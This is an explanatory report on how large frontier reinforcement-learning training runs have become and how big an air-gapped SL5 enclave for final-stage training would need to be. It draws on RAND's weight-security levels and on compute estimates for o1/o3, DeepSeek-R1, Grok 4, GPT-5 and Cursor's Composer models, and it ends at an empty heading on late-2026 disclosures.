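# How large and long frontier reinforcement learning runs have become, and how big a secure enclave for them would need to be

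## Why isolate only the last stage of training, and what that stage consists of

Developers train a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) in stages. During pretraining, historically the largest stage by far, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. During reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages change the model's weights. These are the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

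One idea for keeping weights away from foreign intelligence services is to run only the last stage of training in an enclave, a physically and electronically isolated zone that holds every machine with direct access to the protected weights. Pretraining would stay on ordinary clusters. The cost depends on how large and long reinforcement learning (RL) runs have become. It looks low if RL is a small part of training, and much higher if RL has grown to rival pretraining.

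### Why the weights are the target

The standard account comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. A rival who wants to reproduce a frontier model needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into it, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* now puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

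The harm from a theft would go beyond the financial loss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival state could erase years of technological lead. It adds that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented theft of this kind as of December 2025. RAND does count one leak, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day permanently escaped its developer's control, and cites news reports on models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of documented thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

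### Air gaps and Security Level 5

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. In RAND's description, engineers may run whatever code they like on the weights, provided that the network they use has no outside connection, its USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and no electronic devices enter or leave the room. This works only if people can carry little out in their heads or on paper. Air gaps sometimes fail, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways of getting at weights.

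RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then defined five security levels by the class of attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, a log of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or untargeted attempts | Storage on servers only, strong encryption |
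| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces, or an isolated network for people who need free access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Physically separate storage, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers of defence |

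SL5 is cautiously defined as the level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was not yet possible, and some of its interviewees thought no system would ever be much of a hurdle to attackers of that class. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a technical standard, describes the adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

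Developers were a long way from this in the spring of 2025. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The companies do not publish their security levels, so this is one informed person's estimate.

### The case for a small enclave, and who has made it

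SL5 measures are expensive and slow work down, so a developer would want to apply them to as few machines as possible. The finished model is the most valuable thing to steal, and it exists only once the last stage is under way. Pretraining needs the clusters that are hardest to isolate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes frontier development between 2020 and 2024 as dominated by massive pretraining runs, and gives Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as a typical example. A developer could do a run like that outside the enclave, then carry the pretrained weights in and do the remaining work behind the air gap, so the enclave would need to be only large enough for the last stage.

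This proposal is mostly implicit in the published literature. The closest written version is Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which calls for the US government to fund small pilot facilities that support inference (running a trained model) but not pretraining. The pilots would test the technology and serve as "emergency" secure sites for models found after training to be critical to protect. Full-scale SL5 facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo does not mention RL, but in an RL run the model generates attempts at tasks, which is inference, so a site built for inference could already do a good part of what the run requires.

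The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, wants American laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A laboratory that made that choice midway through training a model would also, in effect, isolate only the later stages. The draft standard reserves its strictest protection for models that pass a capability threshold set by the developer. A pretrained model below the threshold could arguably stay outside the enclaves until RL pushed it over, although the standard places the training of any model already covered inside them.

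Other proposals would isolate more than the last stage of training. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, argues for building and testing superintelligent systems in an air-gapped cluster from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few physical locations during training and deployment, so that outside parties could check how developers use them.

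In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to train military versions of commercial models on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place on copies of the models in a data centre cleared for classified projects. The Decoder adds that company staff would need security clearance to see the data, and that the Pentagon would try unclassified data first. This plan is the closest thing to a real project for late-stage training in a secure facility on top of pretraining done elsewhere, but it has a different purpose, which is to keep the data secret.

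OpenAI has isolated parts of its RL work for yet another reason, to contain the models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, and new controls that cut higher-risk research workloads off from the internet. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". The controls apply to individual workloads, so they provide much less isolation than an air gap around a whole training run.

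If the last stage of training takes little compute, a small enclave can hold it, but a thief who takes the pretrained weights from the ordinary cluster can also repeat it with little compute. The thief would still need the tasks, graders and training methods, but these are hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, points out that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and memories, and can leak through a chat or a glimpse of a screen. So isolating the last stage probably protects most when that stage takes a lot of compute to repeat, which is also when the enclave has to be large.

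### One step of reinforcement learning

An RL run repeats the same cycle many times. Laboratories differ in the details and keep many of them private, but a typical step goes like this:

1. The training software draws a task from a large collection. Suppose it is a program with a bug, together with a set of tests that the model cannot see.
2. The rollout fleet, a group of chips that runs copies of the current model, produces a group of rollouts, say sixteen separate attempts at this one task. The model writes each attempt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Along the way it may open files, run code and read error messages inside an environment, a simulated workplace that is usually a virtual machine on ordinary processors.
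3. A grader scores every rollout. Here it runs the hidden tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The trainer, a separate group of chips, computes an update to the weights.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout fleet, and the next step begins.

The update depends on how each attempt did compared with its group. In the simplest version, the software subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt to get its advantage:

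advantage of attempt *i* = score of attempt *i* − average score of the group

If four of the sixteen attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The trainer shifts the weights to make the tokens in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update, even though generating it took just as much computation. A real step handles many tasks at once, and the system has to either wait for slow rollouts or do other useful work in the meantime.

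A pretraining step is much simpler. The trainer takes a batch of existing text, predicts every next token in parallel, compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the weights. No copies of the model generate text, and there are no environments to run. The weights can stay on the chips that train them, apart from periodic backups.

The fifth item in the list is therefore the difficult one for security. RAND's benchmark for SL4, which SL5 inherits, suggests using hardware to limit the data leaving a protected site each year to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights. Sending one full copy of the weights to a rollout fleet outside the enclave would use twenty years' allowance, and an RL run sends out new weights repeatedly. RAND offers the 5 percent only as an example, and its experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work at all. Even a far looser limit would make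 it hard to leave the rollout fleet outside, unless the developer found a way to shrink the transfer.

### Units, and what sets the size of an enclave

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP (arithmetic operations). As a rule of thumb, a model with *N* active parameters (the weights it uses for any one token) needs about 2*N* FLOP to generate a token and about 6*N* to train on one. Pretraining requires only the 6*N*, while RL requires both because the model has to generate the text it is trained on. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, sixteen rollouts of 50,000 tokens each would take about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP to generate and 4.8 × 10^17 to train on.

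A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing capacity, so a chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. The chips' power draw, in megawatts, shows what kind of building and grid connection they need.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No workload reaches this peak, and the fraction it achieves is called its utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, one GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million GPU-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, the cluster draws about 14 megawatts.

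Three quantities determine how large an enclave must be. The first is the total compute of the last stage. In principle, a 10^25 FLOP run could use 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days or 30,000 for 10 days. But adding chips shortens an RL run only up to a point, because its steps happen in sequence and extra chips do little to speed up a single long rollout.

The hardware in use at once determines how much floor space and power the enclave needs. It includes machines that a FLOP count leaves out, such as the CPUs that run the environments. Monitoring requires more hardware still. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' behaviour takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored.

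The last is the number of days a run occupies the site. One enclave could serve up to twelve models a year if each run took 30 days, but only two if each took six months.

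## Total compute: what the first reasoning models used

The first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, came out between September 2024 and the spring of 2025. Their RL stages were small by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI disclosed only a ratio between two of its models. DeepSeek, Nvidia and Microsoft published enough detail for outsiders to estimate absolute figures, but the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about chip utilization.

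### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, reported that the model kept improving "with more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)". A chart showed o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students, rising with training compute. The compute axis was logarithmic and had no units, so readers could work out the ratio of compute between two points but not the absolute amount at either.

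When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". A chart in the launch livestream plotted the AIME scores of o1 and o3 against compute, with the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, thinks the axis almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scores around 25 percent on the AIME. If that figure included pretraining, the model would probably do very badly on the contest. GPT-4o, a full-sized OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning training, scores 9.3 percent on the 2024 AIME in a comparison that DeepSeek published. Reading the axis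 as total compute would also mean that OpenAI had trained a whole series of o1 models on barely started pretraining runs, which would be odd. OpenAI's wording also supports the RL-only reading, because the sentence about the extra order of magnitude begins by describing a scaling path retraced "this time in RL".

So the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 is fairly well supported. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of how RL results improve with compute, repeats the figure as "more than" tenfold and mentions a similar increase at xAI from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Because o3 came only four months after o1, forecasters also used the increase to predict that RL compute would soon catch up with pretraining compute.

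The tenfold ratio between o3's and o1's RL compute is of little use for sizing an enclave without a baseline. OpenAI's statements fit an o1 RL stage of 10^22 FLOP as well as one of 10^25. In the first case, o3's RL stage would have taken 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could supply in a month at 40 percent utilisation. In the second, it would have taken 10^26 FLOP, which would require 100,000 H100s for a month at the same utilisation.

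### DeepSeek-R1: the estimate

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with benchmark scores close to o1's. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The main step was an RL run directly on the pretrained model, which produced an intermediate model, R1-Zero.

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no training cost, so Ege Erdil estimated one in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. The method is to count the tokens that the model generated and multiply by the operations each token needs:

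FLOP = updates × rollouts per update × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Erdil used the paper's charts to estimate about 8,000 updates and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout. The paper doesn't give the number of rollouts per update, so Erdil borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 rollouts. The last factor is 8, the same total as in the usual rule of thumb. Erdil split it evenly between generation and the update because DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism (the part of the model that uses information from earlier text) roughly doubles the compute needed to generate a token.

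8,000 × 65,536 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The first three factors give about 2 trillion generated tokens. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate puts the RL run at roughly 20 percent of pretraining compute. The RL run would have cost about $1 million at the efficiency DeepSeek had achieved in pretraining. Erdil said the borrowed batch size was the biggest source of uncertainty and thought the estimate could easily be too high by a factor of two.

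### DeepSeek-R1: the published figures

Later in 2025 a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in Nature, with a long supplement. In that supplement, to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek gave the hardware, hours and cost. An updated version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supplied the missing training settings. For the R1-Zero run, they compare with the estimate as follows:

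| R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | about 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 512 H800s |
| Time | 7 to 8 days | 198 hours (just over 8 days) |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000, at $2 an hour | 101,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained R1 on the same 512 chips for another 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours. That phase alternated RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Creating the examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. Including R1-Zero, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The two training phases together would have occupied the cluster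 for less than twelve days.

Converting these hours to FLOP requires a guess about efficiency. V3's pretraining averaged about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, slightly less than the 1.4 × 10^18 of an H100 at 40 percent utilisation. At that rate, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours come to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the full 147,000 to about 1.8 × 10^23. The R1-Zero figure is about a fifth of Erdil's.

The batch size more than explains the gap. Erdil assumed 128 times too many rollouts per update and nearly 100 times too many overall, so the estimate should have been off by a factor of about 100, not five. With DeepSeek's own settings and the average length left at 4,000 tokens, Erdil's formula gives 21 billion tokens and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The true average length was probably higher, since answers grew longer during training and DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates.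 But even an average of 12,000 tokens would bring the total to only 2 or 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

If these calculations are roughly right, and an H800's peak speed is taken as equal to an H100's, the chips averaged somewhere between 2 and 8 percent of their peak speed. DeepSeek's description of its system offers plausible reasons. The chips generated 8,192 answers at a time, only 16 per chip, and a chip that writes so few answers token by token spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Each batch served for 16 updates, so there were about 650 batches, averaging 18 minutes each. The rest of the work had to wait for the longest answers in each batch, and DeepSeek used a special decoding method to shorten that wait. The same chips also took turns at generating, scoring and training, and had to unload one set of models before loading the next.

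Erdil had considered very low utilisation but judged it unrealistic. The two errors largely cancelled, so the cost estimate of $1 million was only about three times too high.

R1's RL compute as a share of pretraining therefore depends on the unit. Erdil's estimate is 20 percent. In GPU-hours, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* gives 3.75 percent for R1-Zero, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 5 percent for all 147,000 hours. In operations actually performed, R1-Zero's share was probably below 1 percent. GPU-hours are the right unit for sizing an enclave, because a chip waiting for a long answer to finish takes up as much space as a busy one. FLOP figures for RL deserve some suspicion unless it is clear whether they come from counting tokens or from multiplying chip time by an assumed efficiency.

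### Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning

Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a family of reasoning models built from Meta's Llama 3. Only the largest, Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, went through RL for reasoning. Nvidia reports that this took about 140,000 H100-hours on 72 servers with eight chips each, which works out at 576 chips for about ten days. Epoch AI converted the hours at an assumed utilisation of 30 percent:

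140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimate of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP is less than 1 percent of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model from which Nvidia derived Ultra. It uses the chip's 16-bit speed throughout, although Nvidia generated the rollouts at 8-bit precision, where the peak is twice as high. Correcting for that alone could nearly double the estimate. Lower utilisation than assumed would reduce it, probably by a larger factor. Each server ran one copy of the model and worked on one problem at a time, generating 16 answers on eight chips, a lighter load than DeepSeek's. Epoch AI acknowledged that utilisation in RL could differ from its assumption. Given what DeepSeek later published, the estimate seems to reflect the hardware Nvidia tied up more than the arithmetic it did.

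Microsoft's run was far smaller. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe a model with 14 billion parameters and a variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the only one of the two to have had any RL. It trained for 90 steps on 32 H100s, with 64 mathematics problems per step and eight answers to each, or 46,080 rollouts in all. Epoch AI took 10,000 tokens as a typical answer length, judging by eye from a chart:

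46,080 rollouts × 10,000 tokens × 14 billion parameters × 6 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

Including generation, the total is below 10^20 FLOP and is less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute. Yet those 90 steps raised the model's AIME score by more than 10 percentage points, and both versions beat much larger models on several benchmarks.

Both models had already learned to reason by imitating other models before RL began, so their small RL runs are weak evidence that a strong reasoning model needs little RL compute. Nvidia first fine-tuned Ultra on a collection that included about 3.9 million reasoning examples, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. That brought Ultra close to R1's level, and the RL stage then had to improve it beyond R1. Microsoft fine-tuned its model on more than 1.4 million examples written by OpenAI's o3-mini. This took 16 billion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP,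 roughly 35 times as much compute as the RL that followed. Further RL brought no more gains, and Abdin and colleagues took this as a hint that the fine-tuned model was already near the limit of its performance.

A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so its RL has to discover the reasoning that later models can imitate with less compute. The Nvidia and Microsoft totals exclude the compute that DeepSeek and OpenAI spent on that discovery, which makes R1 the better guide to what a frontier developer needs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, although they acknowledge in the supplement that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

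The Microsoft case also matters for security, because someone who obtains a large set of a frontier model's rollouts can recover part of what an expensive RL stage produced, at a small fraction of the cost and without access to the weights. Erdil suggested that this is why laboratories such as OpenAI might want to keep their models' reasoning secret. An enclave that protected only the weights and let the rollouts out would not prevent this kind of copying.

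### Amodei's remark, and what it implies for o1

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave another clue to the absolute scale of these early runs in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay in favour of export controls on chips. He wrote that every company was still spending little on the RL stage, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He added that companies were working to increase that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

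At $2 per GPU-hour and the efficiency of V3's pretraining, $0.1 million buys about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and $1 million about 6 × 10^23. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported is within this range. Epoch AI was unsure whether Amodei had particular models in mind or was only illustrating a point, and he was presumably making an informed guess about other companies' spending. Still, his remark makes it unlikely that any RL stage of that period cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI equates with roughly 10^26 FLOP.

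Amodei also wrote that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale with similar results". If he is right, and o1's RL stage took about as much hardware time as R1's, then o3's would have taken around 1.5 million H800-hours, a little over half of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. About 2,000 H800s could supply that in a month.

This is the best available guess at the missing baseline, but it is weak. Similar benchmark scores are little evidence of similar compute, as Microsoft's run shows. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was a larger model than R1, and so took more compute to train on each token, because OpenAI charged far more for it. Erdil had looked at the same price difference ($60 per million output tokens against $2.20) and attributed most of it to OpenAI's profit margin. No one outside the two companies knows whose training was more efficient.

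Epoch AI concluded that o1 and most likely o3 used less compute for RL than the largest training runs of the time used in total, but probably not many orders of magnitude less. Those largest runs used more than 10^26 FLOP. The conclusion that the RL runs used less has held up well. The estimate of how much less rested partly on R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra each having exceeded 10^23 FLOP. After DeepSeek's disclosures, that is true of R1 only if one converts its hardware time to FLOP at a pretraining level of efficiency.

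### What "RL compute" may include

Developers and analysts use the term without an agreed definition, and the differences are large enough to change the size of a facility.

The first source of confusion is whether an estimate counts rollouts. Epoch AI's calculation for R1 counts both generating the tokens and training on them, while its calculation for Phi-4-reasoning-plus uses the factor of 6 that covers only training. The choice hardly affects the FLOP total, because generation normally adds only a third, but it greatly affects hardware time. Nvidia found that generation took up most of each step, so a developer that reported only the hours spent computing updates would leave out more than half of the machines' time. Token-counting formulas also omit the models that grade answers. Nvidia used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge Ultra's answers, and DeepSeek used separate reward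 models for questions without a checkable answer.

It is harder to decide whether supervised fine-tuning belongs to the last stage of training. It is not RL, but it often comes between RL stages, as it did in R1, and it can produce most of the improvement, as it did for Microsoft. Epoch AI thought RL was probably the main driver of progress at the frontier but was "not too sure about this". There may also be several RL stages. After its 140,000 hours on reasoning, Nvidia ran two shorter RL stages on Ultra to improve how it follows instructions and how helpful people find it. A developer that isolated the last stage would have to decide where in such a sequence it begins.

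Almost all of the published figures leave out experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, before training the full-sized one, and the 147,000 hours don't include those trials. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, an academic-style study of how to do RL, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which is more chip time than DeepSeek used for R1. The study's largest single run took 100,000 of those hours.

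The pattern also holds for whole companies. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public. Epoch AI compared each company's compute spending with the estimated training cost of the models it released about one quarter later, and found that most of the money went to other things, such as experiments at various scales. These figures cover all research and development, so they do not give a multiplier for RL in particular.

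The amount of this overhead that an enclave would have to handle depends on which model the experiments use. DeepSeek could have run its smaller-model trials on an ordinary cluster without exposing the large model's weights. A full-sized run would have to take place inside the enclave to protect those weights, and if it failed halfway and had to start again, it would occupy the enclave for longer than published figures for successful runs suggest.

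## Share of training: whether reinforcement learning now matches pretraining

By late 2026, RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute at some developers, but perhaps not at others. xAI announced near-parity in July 2025, and the coding company Cursor has since used more compute on the later stages of training its models than their pretraining took. The larger laboratories mostly don't disclose the split, so outsiders have to infer it.

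The share of training compute that goes to RL is a poor measure of how large an RL run is, because the share also rises when pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers everything after pretraining and in reasoning models consists largely of RL. On that pattern, a model like OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would take about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could deliver the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Post-training's share would rise from 1 percent to 9 percent, but it would use no more chips than before and would fit in the same enclave.

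If a developer doubles its RL and quadruples its pretraining, RL's share of training falls even though the enclave has to grow. The share matters mainly because it limits how fast RL can keep growing.

### Grok 4

xAI made the first public claim of parity with pretraining in its announcement *Grok 4* (2025), writing that it had used "Colossus, our 200,000 GPU cluster" to run RL "at pretraining scale". The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", and new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient. xAI had also collected many more tasks with checkable answers, which had previously been mostly mathematics and code.

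A chart in the launch video compared pretraining compute with RL compute. It showed Grok 4 with the same amount of pretraining as its predecessor, Grok 3, and ten times as much RL. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of AI scaling, reproduces the chart in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* and takes it to suggest that pretraining and RL compute had become equal.

At the launch, Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, according to R&D World. The second increase fits the chart only if it refers to RL compute alone. If Grok 3's RL took a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, total compute rose from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining figure, a factor of about 1.8. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, also credited Colossus with enabling ten times more RL compute than any rival model had used, but xAI had no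 way of knowing its rivals' figures.

xAI gave no FLOP figure. To get one, we need an estimate of Grok 3's pretraining, and outside estimates mostly run from 1 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with some higher. Grok 3 had about 100,000 H100s to train on. At 40 percent utilisation they would take 29 days to reach the lower figure and 87 days to reach the higher one, so both are feasible. The money points to the same range. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, which buys 250 million GPU-hours at $2 each. At 40 percent utilisation that comes to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP for both stages together.

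It is less clear whether the bars on the chart measured arithmetic operations or chip time. The difference is large because chips do much less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. The table is based on a ratio of one quarter, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's. xAI might also have counted its sixfold efficiency gain as extra compute. If so, the actual number of operations would be a sixth of what the bar shows.

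| If the equal bars measured... | Grok 4's RL, with pretraining at 1 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4's RL, with pretraining at 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Chip time | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Operations, multiplied by six for efficiency | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The short time between releases makes the largest of these figures unlikely. xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, 142 days later. If all 200,000 chips had worked on RL throughout that time at 10 percent utilisation, they would have produced about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI could have started earlier or achieved better utilisation, but it also needed chips for experiments and for serving Grok to the public. A range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP covers most plausible readings.

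xAI's wording also leaves open whether the run used the whole cluster, and for how long. Half of the 250 million GPU-hours would occupy 200,000 chips for 26 days or 100,000 chips for 52. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* describes the original Colossus as having roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and about 30,000 newer GB200s, with a power capacity of about 300 megawatts. So 300 megawatts is a reasonable upper limit on what Grok 4's RL drew, and the true figure could be half that or less.

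### GPT-5

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, and OpenAI reached a high share of RL differently. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the last, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. At the time, extra compute improved models more in post-training than in pretraining, but OpenAI could not quickly scale up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments and more high-quality tasks, and larger models are slower and more expensive to run in RL environments. With Anthropic ahead in coding and the public expecting a GPT-5, OpenAI probably scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

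This explains why RL's share rose, but not by how much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's RL used 10 to 200 percent as much compute as its pretraining, or 9 to 67 percent of the two stages combined. That range is too wide to show which stage used more. If Epoch AI is right about the totals, GPT-5's RL stage would have used less compute than GPT-4.5's whole training run, even at the top of the range.

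Ord offers a clue to how much RL GPT-5 received in absolute terms. OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The gap between o1 and o3 was about the same size, and OpenAI had increased RL tenfold between those two models, so GPT-5's results are consistent with another tenfold increase. If o1's RL took about as much chip time as DeepSeek-R1's, GPT-5's would have taken around 15 million H800-hours, which about 20,000 chips could supply in a month. Every step in this estimate is weakly supported, and GPT-5's gains could have come from better tasks or a better base model instead. Still, the estimate shows that the RL stage of a leading model in 2025 could have been several times smaller than Grok 4's.

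### Cursor's Composer models

The clearest cases of RL overtaking pretraining come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor trains its own models for the editor, called Composer, starting from base models that others pretrained. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, it scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, adds that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If RL compute grew twentyfold and ended slightly above pretraining compute, it must have started at about 5 percent of that level.

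Cursor's Composer 2.5, from May 2026, allows a rough estimate of the absolute scale because *Introducing Composer 2.5* names its base model, Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot publishes. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's statement that 85 percent of the compute budget went to extra training and RL. The other 15 percent is presumably Moonshot's pretraining. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot pretrained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Cursor's 85 percent would then be about 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

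Another outside estimate is higher. The commentator elie (2026) calculated in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* that the total compute would have been enough to pretrain a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. That is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and 85 percent of it is 5.7 × 10^25.

Both figures overstate the RL. Cursor's extra training includes continued pretraining, in which the model goes on predicting text (mostly code) before RL begins. The 85 percent covers both. Cursor's later stages take nearly six times as much compute as the original pretraining, but probably no more than Grok 4's RL took a year earlier. The share is high largely because the base model took little compute to pretrain.

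Cursor's security position is also unusual. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5's pretrained weights, so everything Cursor might want to keep secret comes from the later stages of training. That will change with the much larger model Cursor is now training from scratch with SpaceXAI. The new model uses ten times as much total compute, on Colossus 2, a cluster with the capacity of a million H100s. Ten times the estimates above is 2 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. If Cursor gave half of that to RL, the RL stage would take 1 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

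### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late 2026

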